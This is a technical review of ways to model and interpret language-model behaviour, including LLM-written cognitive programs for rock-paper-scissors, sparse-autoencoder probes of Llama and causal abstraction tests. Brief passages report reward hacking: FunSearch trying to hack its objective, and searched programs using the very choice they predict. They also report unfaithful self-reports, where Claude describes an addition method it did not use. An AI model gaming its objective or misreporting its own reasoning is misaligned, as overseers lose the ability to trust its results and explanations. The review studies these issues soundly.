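Researchers wrote down the learning rules, the utility models and Wurgaft and colleagues' two ideal predictors before fitting them. A hand-written model can only include processes that someone thought of. If a network does something else, fitting adjusts the model's existing parameters to match the behavior, so a habit of repeating choices can appear as a low learning rate for outcomes that are worse than expected. Most of the available equations also come from research on people, and a language model may approach the same task in a way psychologists had no reason to consider.

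Some researchers use a language model to write candidate process models as programs that might have produced the recorded behaviour. The researchers supply that behaviour and a way to score the programs.

### How the search works

The method grew out of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new mathematical results by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a short program to raise its score. FunSearch picks earlier programs by score and puts them in the prompt in ranked order, as examples to improve on (*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, 2026). In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch to model the choices of people and animals. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) then used FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, to compare how people and language models play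 rock-paper-scissors.

Their search starts from a short Python function. Its inputs are the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the payoff and any numbers stored from earlier rounds. Its outputs are the updated stored numbers and a score for each possible next move. At first all three scores are equal, so the function predicts every move with a probability of one third. The search then repeats four steps:

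1. A language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the current program and some earlier ones with their scores, and proposes edits.
2. The computer fits the new program's free parameters, of which there can be at most ten, to the recorded choices.
3. It scores the program on how well it predicts choices left out of the fit, and on how simple its code is.
4. Programs that score well go into later prompts for further revision.

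The measure of simplicity is Halstead effort, an estimate from software engineering of how hard a program is to understand. If the code has $N_1$ operators and $N_2$ operands (the things operators act on), of which $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are distinct, the effort is

$$E = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}\cdot(N_1+N_2)\,\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2)$$

The Rescorla-Wagner update, `v = v + a * (r - v)`, has four operators, all different, and five operands, three of them different, which gives it an effort of about 84. A version with separate rates for good and bad surprises needs a comparison, a choice between two rates and three more operands, which raises the effort to about 279. The search keeps the second version only if it predicts better. The Bayesian information criterion would be less useful here because every program is allowed ten parameters.

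### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

The human data came from an earlier experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Each person played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, scoring 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would beat their own last move. The other eight tracked the player's habits and played to beat the move they predicted. A player can protect against these eight by choosing at random, but then cannot exploit any of the bots.

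Wang and colleagues had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) play under similar conditions. Each model played 20 games against every bot and made 90,000 choices in all. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, probably because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed bots. GPT-OSS-120B won less and less often as its games went on.

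The researchers ran the search on half of each player's games and tested the resulting programs on the other half, comparing them with three baselines. The first was the Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic al ideal of playing each move a third of the time. The second was a learning model from behavioural game theory, which they extended to respond to the last two rounds. The third was a recurrent neural network, which updates a set of stored numbers after every round and can learn almost any pattern, but is hard to interpret.

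All the other methods predicted far better than the equilibrium. The AlphaEvolve programs predicted better than the game-theory model for all five kinds of player. They did about as well as the recurrent network for people and GPT-OSS-120B, and better for the other three. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted in those three cases. For every method, they reported the best of three runs, chosen using the test games, so all the scores are probably slightly too high.

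A program's score is the typical probability it assigns to the player's actual move. The best-scoring programs were long, and many shorter ones did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues therefore considered the programs that no other program beat on both score and simplicity, kept those within 0.005 of the best score, and studied the simplest. If the best program scored 0.492 and two simpler ones scored 0.489 and 0.480, they would study the one that scored 0.489.

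### What the programs keep track of

All five programs combine two components. One is a set of learned values for the player's own moves. In four of the programs this is a table of 27 values, one for each move after each combination of the two players' last moves, while the program for GPT-OSS-120B has only three. The other component is a record of the opponent's moves, which the program uses to predict the next one. The main difference between the programs is in this record:

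| Player | Numbers in the record | What they track |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 9 | How often each move follows each of the opponent's moves |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | How often each move follows each pair of the opponent's moves |

Suppose a bot repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors, and has just played rock as its tenth move. It has played rock four times and the other two moves three times each. A player that tracks only these frequencies thinks rock is slightly more likely than the others, so it plays paper. The bot also plays paper, and they tie. A player that tracks which move follows which has seen paper come after rock three times out of three, so it plays scissors and wins.

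In the long run the cycling bot plays every move equally often, so a player who relies on move frequencies gains no useful information and earns about 0.67 points a round. If the bot keeps to its cycle 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two moves at random, a player who tracks which move follows which earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.05 = 2.65 points a round. Some patterns require tracking more than the previous move. If a bot repeats rock, rock, paper, then rock is followed by rock half the time and by paper the other half, but two rocks in a row are always followed by paper.

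Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger networks win more because they keep these more complex records. The programs do differ, since the human program predicted every language model's choices significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs were similarly worse at predicting people. But the size of the record may not explain the difference in winning. The stronger networks' advantage was largest against two bots whose next move depends on their own last move and on whether it won, lost or tied. A record of which move follows which captures such a rule only partly. For example, it predicts the bot's moves while the bot keeps losing, because the bot then changes its move in the same way every round.

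The table of 27 values can capture the whole rule, because the two players' last moves determine who won. The human program also has a table of this size, but in the published code it looks up the opponent's side of the table using its running average of the opponent's moves. If older moves fade quickly from that average, it mostly reflects the latest move, and the human program can also learn to respond to patterns. Comparing three numbers with nine therefore makes the human program look simpler than it is.

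The prompts could also have led to longer records for the language models, because they listed every earlier round and told the models to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round but had to remember earlier results. The choices also don't clearly distinguish records of nine numbers from records of 27, because the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's players almost equally well, with scores within 0.017 of the best.

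Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and say they do not claim to have found how people or networks actually choose. When they replayed real games and had the programs pick each next move, the programs' win rates closely matched the players'. This is an easier test than having a program play whole games on its own. They also multiplied all the payoffs by ten, which changes neither the winning moves nor the ideal strategy, and tested the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash on new games. Its score fell from 0.491 to 0.462, which they call a relatively minor decline, but the program lost about 18% of its advantage over random guessing, which would score 0.333.

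### A program for each wrong answer

Researchers can also search for the process behind a single answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a language model a program for the correct rule, and the model proposed edits to a few lines of the program. They ran every edited program and kept those that produced the same wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

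LeGris and colleagues found at least one such program for 51.5% of the wrong answers from Qwen3.5-27B, and for 54.4% of those from GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort and 62.8% at low effort. The programs for wrong answers tended to be shorter than the correct ones. Editing can only shorten a program or leave its length unchanged, so they also compared the error programs with programs edited to give the right answer. Relative to these, the error programs were 29.3% shorter for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, 18.6% shorter at high effort and 11.9% shorter for the more accurate Qwen model. They conclude that networks with less ability or less time to reason use simpler rules, as people seem to do.

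This method is given each answer before it searches for a program that produces it, so the shares above don't measure how well it predicts answers. A useful comparison would be how often it finds a program for an arbitrary wrong grid that no one gave as an answer. Many of the programs also solve at least one of the puzzle's examples, which the search did not require, and this provides some independent support for them. For Qwen, 40.0% of the programs solved some of the examples and 6.7% solved all of them.

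In a recovery test with 148 artificial errors, the search found a program that reproduced the answer in all but one case, but it found the program that had generated the answer in only about two thirds of cases. Different mistakes can produce the same answer. For example, one puzzle requires the solver to expand single cells into squares of a new colour, and the wrong answer leaves the centre of each square unchanged. The solver might have recoloured only the background cells, or drawn the outline and forgotten to fill it in.

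### Small networks that imitate the choices

Instead of choosing the equations themselves, researchers can also train a recurrent network to imitate the recorded choices and keep it small enough to interpret. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used this method on choices by monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units, each storing one number between trials, outperformed more than 30 hand-written models at predicting the animals' choices.

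When a model stores only one number and there are two options, that number amounts to a preference for one option over the other. Researchers can plot how much a win or a loss changes that preference from any starting point, and different processes give different plots. A simple value learner that keeps losing on option A becomes indifferent between the options. A Bayesian learner built on the assumption that exactly one option is good treats each loss on A as evidence for B, and ends up strongly preferring B. The one-unit network trained on a monkey's choices drifted towards indifference.

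In the two-unit network, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option after a loss, rather than towards zero, as Ji-An and colleagues had expected. When they added this drift to a hand-written learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) makes the network readable in a different way, by limiting the information that flows through it. The network stores five numbers, each with its own update rule. Noise can corrupt anything that passes into an update rule or from one trial to the next, and training penalizes the network for sending information through clearly. The network therefore learns to send only the information it needs, and noise obscures the rest. Miller and colleagues tested this on choices from a simulated learner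 that kept a running value for each of two options. After training, exactly two of the five numbers still carried information. They closely followed the two values, and each changed only when the simulated learner chose the corresponding option. On rats' choices, the method fitted about as well as the best hand-written model.

Neither group trained its imitating networks on a language model's choices. Miller and colleagues' artificial learners were simulations of known rules. Ji-An and colleagues did apply their plots to a trained network, an agent that had learned to play a two-step task for reward. They could plot the agent's own choice probabilities, so they didn't need a second network to imitate it. Earlier researchers had concluded from the agent's pattern of repeated choices that it planned with a model of where each action leads. Its plot looked more like Bayesian inference about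 which outcome currently gives more reward, with small deviations that depended on the history of earlier trials.

Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices per language model, which would be plenty for training a tiny recurrent network to imitate one. Such networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal before they outperformed hand-written models. Interpreting the trained network would be harder. A recurrent network has to summarise the past in its stored numbers, so it will represent any player as keeping a running summary, even a language model that rereads the full list of rounds before each move.

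### When the search only rewards fit

A search that tries many programs will also find some that score well without explaining anything. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Novikov, a member of the FunSearch team, recalls the system's attempts to hack its objective. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* measures the problem in models of people. Its search system, DisCo, rejects programs that break certain rules, such as those that use the choice they are supposed to predict or give different outputs for the same input. It also has a language model remove or merge parameters whose estimates rise and fall together or hardly vary from person to person.

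On the two-step task, programs from the full system had an average Bayesian information criterion of 221 on new participants. Without either check, the average fell to 158, a large apparent improvement, but the scores now varied widely between runs. Of the programs the search accepted, 17.8% gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. An earlier system, GeCCo, also let the language model edit the code that calculates the likelihood. On each of three tasks, two of its five final models were invalid, some because they used people's responses and others because of errors such as choice probabilities that did not add up to one.

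The rock-paper-scissors search is safer in this respect because its programs receive only past rounds. The search also rewards short code, which discourages redundant parameters, but it does not test for them. A program that predicts well may still contain two parameters that can offset each other, as a learning rate and an inverse temperature sometimes can.

The program a search finds may depend on the data the search was given, even if the program is valid and has no redundant parameters. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, ran GeCCo on the choices of 72 people who had talked through their reasoning while deciding between gambles. The language model was given only the choices in one condition, and both the choices and transcripts of the reasoning in the other. Adding the transcripts improved the average fit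 to unseen choices and, for 69.4% of people, led to a structurally different program. The most common change was from programs that explicitly subtract one option's value from the other's to programs that first calculate each option's overall value.

The 69.4% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two searches on the same choices would find different structures. Each person made only 19 choices, and Xie and colleagues held back ten for testing, so repeated searches might well differ even without transcripts. Some of the changes may also be smaller than they look, because the softmax rule for two options already depends only on the difference between their values. For a language model, the obvious counterpart of a transcript is the chain of thought, but GPT-4 did not always follow its chain of thought when decoding ciphers.

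### Does the search prefer familiar theories?

A language model that writes cognitive models was trained on a great deal of psychology, so it may propose the theories that appeared most often in its training data. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on ideas about people, but in their published prompt they asked for "candidate models of human behavior" and encouraged the language model to draw on the scientific literature. The programs it wrote contain prospect theory, regret and separate learning rates for wins and losses. For both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly all of the programs with the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity used Q-learning, a standard method of updating the values of actions from rewards. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Q-learning is important for describing the behaviour. It could equally be what Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also classified the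 programs, tends to write when asked for a model of learning. LeGris and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own work, because models from the same family both proposed the programs and sorted them into types of error.

DisCo's results also depended on the program it started from. On the two-step task, it did much better starting from a standard learning model than from a nearly empty program. On the other two tasks, one on learning and one on memory, the nearly empty program led to better results, so starting from the accepted theory seems to have held the search back.

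A recurrent network is not built on psychological theory, so it should have predicted better than the programs if familiar theories had missed a large part of the behaviour. It never clearly did, which is some reassurance. However, it predicted worse than the programs for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1, so it did not capture all the structure in their choices, and both methods could have missed the same thing. Tiny networks have already revealed patterns in animals' choices that the hand-written models missed.

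A recovery test would be more direct. Researchers could invent a rule that isn't in any textbook, simulate a player that follows it, and see whether the search finds the rule or returns Q-learning with a few adjustments. They could also repeat the search with program-writing models from different companies, though these were probably all trained on the same textbooks.

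## Tests of fitted models against a network's internal computation

If a network's weights are open, researchers can check whether a fitted process model also describes how the network makes its choices. They look for each of the model's variables in the network's activity, then change that activity to see whether the choices change as the model predicts.

For the slot-machine learner, the variables are the machines' values and the surprises. Researchers can record the network's activity on each trial and train a probe, a small model, to predict one of these numbers from the activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

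The last step therefore matters most, and a fitted model makes it a stricter test by predicting the size of the effect. If $\beta$ is 10, adding 0.1 to machine A's stored value should add 1 to the log-odds of choosing A. A choice probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.73, and machine B's stored value should stay the same. Finding only that the choices changed would be much weaker evidence.

### A surprise signal in Llama

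*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its two-step task is simpler than the one with the spaceships because it involves no chance. Going left always leads to an apple and going right to an orange. This first move earns nothing, and a second move, left or right, earns points that depend on the route. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds to give it some experience. It often found the best route, while the smaller 8B version did no better than chance.

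A learner can only solve this task by giving the first move credit for what it leads to. Q-learning does this by including the value of the next state in the prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, set to 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose going left has a value of 5 and the best move at the apple has a value of 9. The prediction error on reaching the apple is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value of going left to 5.39. A "myopic" version with $\gamma$ set to 0 is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It learns nothing useful about the first move because that move is never immediately rewarded.

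Demircan and colleagues compared three models of Llama's choices by their negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic version scored 2,864, and a model that only counted how often Llama had made each move scored 5,745. If the scores cover the 4,600 moves that Llama chose itself, Q-learning gave each move a probability only about 3% higher on average than the myopic version did.

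The repetition model did worse than chance. If Demircan and colleagues had fitted the strength of the repetition, the model could have matched chance with a strength of zero. They therefore probably didn't fit it, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether Llama repeats itself. A better rival model would combine Q-learning with repetition, an extension they suggest.

### Finding the signal among many features

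The next step was to look for the prediction error inside Llama. At each token, every one of Llama's 80 layers passes on a list of 8,192 numbers. Single numbers in such a list are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a problem that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, discuss under its usual name, polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

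$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list, $d_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce $h$ accurately while keeping the total activity of its features low. Most features are therefore zero for any one token, and researchers hope that each of the others represents something recognisable.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, with up to 16,384 features. The training data included versions of the task in which the payouts or the routes changed partway through. They correlated the features with the Q-learning model's prediction errors. The most closely matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error, so the two share about a third of their variance.

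Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.58. The 80 autoencoders had room for 1.3 million features, and searching that many would turn up some match for almost any signal in a small dataset. However, only a few dozen features per layer were active, which left a few thousand candidates, and the researchers had 18,000 recordings per layer.

More likely, the search found a signal that only resembles prediction error. The game has only four possible endings, so large prediction errors tend to occur with large payouts and in early rounds. A feature that tracked large payouts would therefore also correlate with prediction error. The versions of the game that change partway through help distinguish the two, because they make familiar payouts surprising, and in the runs that Demircan and colleagues plotted, the feature jumped when the prediction error did. However, they also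 averaged the prediction error over the last four moves, partly because this matched Llama's activity well, so the correlation of 0.58 is probably a little too high. Repeating the search for simpler signals, such as the latest payout, would show how good a match to expect from a signal that only resembles prediction error.

### Switching the feature off

Before each of Llama's choices, the researchers set the matching feature to zero in the autoencoder and replaced the activity in layer 34 with the resulting reconstruction. Llama earned significantly less, and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with prediction error, and Q-learning fitted the choices as well as before. Forcing the matching feature to −10 also weakened the correlations between later features and the Q-learning model's values and errors.

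The control is easy to pass, because a feature unrelated to prediction error may have little to do with the game. Removing a feature that only encoded the payouts would also reduce Llama's earnings and make it look less like a Q-learner. The experiment is good evidence that Llama uses this feature to learn from the game, but weaker evidence that the feature is a prediction error. A better test would raise the feature after a single outcome. If the feature is a prediction error, Llama should become more likely to repeat the move that led to that outcome, and its preferences at the other fruit should not change.

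Demircan and colleagues found similar features in two more tasks. In the first, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a five-by-five grid. Switching off four features whose correlation with prediction error was at least 0.75 made its predictions significantly worse, while switching off four control features barely affected them. The second task had no rewards. Llama read a long series of words in which each word could be followed by only four others, so the best possible accuracy at predicting the next word was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%, and switching off one feature lowered this to 18.9%.

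Even if the feature in layer 34 is a prediction error, Llama cannot use it exactly as Q-learning does, for much the same reason that GPT-3 could not make 200 updates in a row. In Q-learning, each error affects the next. But a transformer layer receives activity from earlier tokens only through the layers below it, so an error in layer 34 cannot affect the next one there. So a network may contain one of a model's variables without following the model's update rule.

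Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to suggest changes to a process model. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped sparse features into 270 "parcels" according to which tasks activate them, which leaves far fewer candidates to search. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. They then used patterns of parcel activity to refine standard models of human decision-making, which improved the models' predictions of held-out choices.

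### Attention heads and a model of human memory

The same approach can explain a single component of a network. An attention head is a part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If the text contains "cat table" and later "cat" again, the head attends to the word after the first "cat" and makes the network more likely to predict "table" next.

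Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared these heads with a well-known model of how people recall lists. (The team includes all three researchers behind the tiny recurrent networks described above.) When people recall the words of a list in any order, one word tends to bring back its neighbours, especially the next one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a context that drifts as each word arrives:

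$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

$t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what that word adds, and $\rho$ keeps the length of the context vector at one. In this model $\beta$ is the rate of drift, not an inverse temperature. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and each word adds something unrelated to the rest, the latest word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the one before it 0.50 and the one before that 0.36. Neighbouring words therefore share much of their context, so recalling one helps to recall the other. Recall tends to move forward because a word enters only the context of the words that follow it. When $\beta$ is 1, the model recalls the list in order.

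Li and colleagues show that CMR can be rewritten as a two-layer transformer. A head in the first layer finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieves that occurrence's context, which works much like a position in the list. A head in the second layer uses that context to find the word that came next. This arrangement is one of two known designs for an induction head. The main difference is that CMR updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer assigns all its positions at once.

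They also fitted CMR's four parameters to the attention of individual heads in 12 language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, using random sequences repeated twice. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. A bell curve is symmetrical, so an asymmetrical curve with no connection to memory would have been a stricter comparison. CMR is also flexible enough to fit a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current word instead of the word after it, which makes a good fit less informative.

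Li and colleagues then removed the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best and measured how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. In most models, this improvement shrank more than when they removed the same number of random heads. Many of the removed heads were presumably induction heads, which were already known to help transformers learn from context, and Li and colleagues accept that a property other than the fit to CMR may explain the result. Comparing induction heads that fit CMR well with equally strong ones that fit it badly would be more informative, because both groups would continue repeated sequences.

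### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction is a more formal way to test whether a network carries out an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. To test this with an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copy its activity at the place where they expect to find $a+b$. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3 and paste the copied activity into the same place. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 to 3 and answers 12 instead of 6.

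A single swap leaves other possibilities open. With these particular digits, a place that held $b+c$ or $a+c$ would also produce 12. Taking the activity from a run on 4, 7 and 9 would separate them:

| What the place holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 17 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| The finished sum | 15 | 20 |
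| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share on which the two agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and treats this accuracy as a measure of how closely an algorithm describes a network.

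Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge how two sentences are logically related when both contain words such as "every" and "not". BERT was right 88% of the time, and its internal computation partly followed the tree of logical steps used to generate the correct answers. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and did not follow the tree.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) tested the three-number sum on a GPT-2 small model trained until it added perfectly. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 the network had finished the sum. Between those layers, no partial sum described the network well for all inputs. The best was $a+b$, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes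 the second.

The hypothesis that the network computes the whole sum in one step was perfectly accurate in every layer because it specifies almost nothing about how the network gets there. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also count how many inputs a hypothesis with some internal structure can explain. They use different algorithms to explain different inputs and leave the rest unexplained, so a researcher can choose between explaining more inputs and explaining fewer of them more accurately.

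### The same answers from different algorithms

The universality hypothesis, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also discuss, holds that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If a strong form of it were true, a process model confirmed in one network would probably apply to others trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2.

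Some networks use the Clock algorithm, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. In the Pizza algorithm, the network instead averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. For 11 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 gives 2, which is also correct.

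The two algorithms should differ in how strongly they support an answer. The midpoint of two neighbouring numbers is near the edge of the circle and has a clear direction, while the midpoint of 12 and 6 is at the centre and has none. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. The answers may therefore be identical, so a researcher would also need to record the network's probabilities, which depend more on how far apart the two numbers are under the Pizza algorithm.

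*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights were enough to change which algorithm it learned. As the researchers varied the network's width and attention strength, they found sharp transitions between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used more complicated procedures.

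According to a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to evenly spaced candidates, about four apart in one example from a Pizza network, and groups with different spacings together single out one answer. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* suggests that the networks may share the geometry of their representations. Whether Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

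In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

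A psychologist would naturally try the school method first as a process model, and Claude's own description would seem to confirm it. Some errors could help to tell the methods apart. Forgetting to carry gives 85, and so could a poor estimate on the parallel routes, but a poor estimate could also give 105, which a forgotten carry cannot.

### Many algorithms in one network

Conversely, several algorithms may fit the same network. Behaviour alone can't always distinguish two processes, for reasons described in earlier sections. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal interventions can, using networks small enough to check exhaustively.

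One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activity with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then started from the network instead, looking for parts of it that could do the task alone. They found 85, which had over 500 consistent interpretations each on average.

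The result was similar across many networks. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and their activity, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Wider networks had more explanations. However, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. A fitted learning model has to match the network over long and varied histories, which should rule out many more alternative explanations.

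Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since any explanation that works is enough for prediction or control. Identifying which algorithm the network uses requires stricter criteria, and in their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that if any reversible mapping is allowed between an algorithm's variables and a network's activity, then any algorithm for a task matches, with perfect interchange accuracy, any network that solves the task. Researchers need such a mapping to test an algorithm, but they usually allow only linear ones, such as a rotation that turns a mixture of neurons into separate variables.

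The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as it is for texts. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input and must be able to lead to every output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. These are mild assumptions for a language model. Roughly, if a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network does not compute them itself. When a researcher swaps one of those variables, the mapping can set the layer's activity to a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

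The theorem proves only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of swaps. It also matched small trained models that could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose with the model's ability.

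These results are a reason to use only simple mappings. The search for prediction error in Llama was fairly conservative by that standard, since it examined one feature at a time. But some small networks store information in a non-linear form, which a linear mapping will miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply by separating implementation from explanation. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that solves its task if the mappings are unrestricted. Each mapping gives a researcher real control over the network, at least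 in principle, which they think is enough for a minimal notion of implementation.

On this view, a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a network decides whether a price lies between two others, and researchers find a variable in it that represents the result of one of the comparisons. If the variable still takes the right value when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of dollars, the algorithm describes something about how the network works. A mapping built only to fit the original examples would probably fail on the lira prices.

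This reply seems right about what makes an explanation useful, but it leaves open which mappings researchers should allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the allowable mappings to differ between kinds of system and task. Testing a mapping on new examples of the same kind is also not enough, because Sutter and colleagues measured their perfect scores on held-out examples. The new examples have to differ from the training examples in a way the mapping was not trained to handle.

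### Networks with no compact algorithm

All these tests assume that there is a short algorithm to find. Méloux and colleagues list this among the main assumptions of research on network internals. The best general evidence for it is that researchers can often remove much of a network without greatly harming its performance. But the smaller network that remains may still be far too complicated to understand.

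Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that some networks are better explained by their architecture, training data and objective than by a process model. A programmer can use under a hundred lines of code to write a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, the network has millions of weights that hold what it has learned about the visual world. Lillicrap and Kording think the code is much easier to understand than the trained network. Wurgaft and colleagues took a similar approach to explain when small transformers memorise. Some knowledge, such as a list of capital cities, can't be shortened to a rule. A network that has learned the list must store something like a table, and any accurate process model of its answers would be just as long.

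This doesn't rule out a short account of a narrower behaviour. A network may store thousands of facts in a form no one can summarise and still use a simple rule to choose between two slot machines. Lillicrap and Kording's view is hardest to dismiss for behaviour that depends on a lot of learned knowledge, such as recognising objects or judging whether a sentence sounds natural.

Failing to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists, since the researchers may have tried the wrong ones. A better test would use the trade-off that Pîslar and colleagues measured, by adding steps to an algorithm and counting how many more swaps it predicts correctly. If a few extra steps correct most of the errors, the network probably has a compact algorithm that the first attempt missed. If each added step corrects only the few inputs it was written for, the algorithm is turning into a lookup table.

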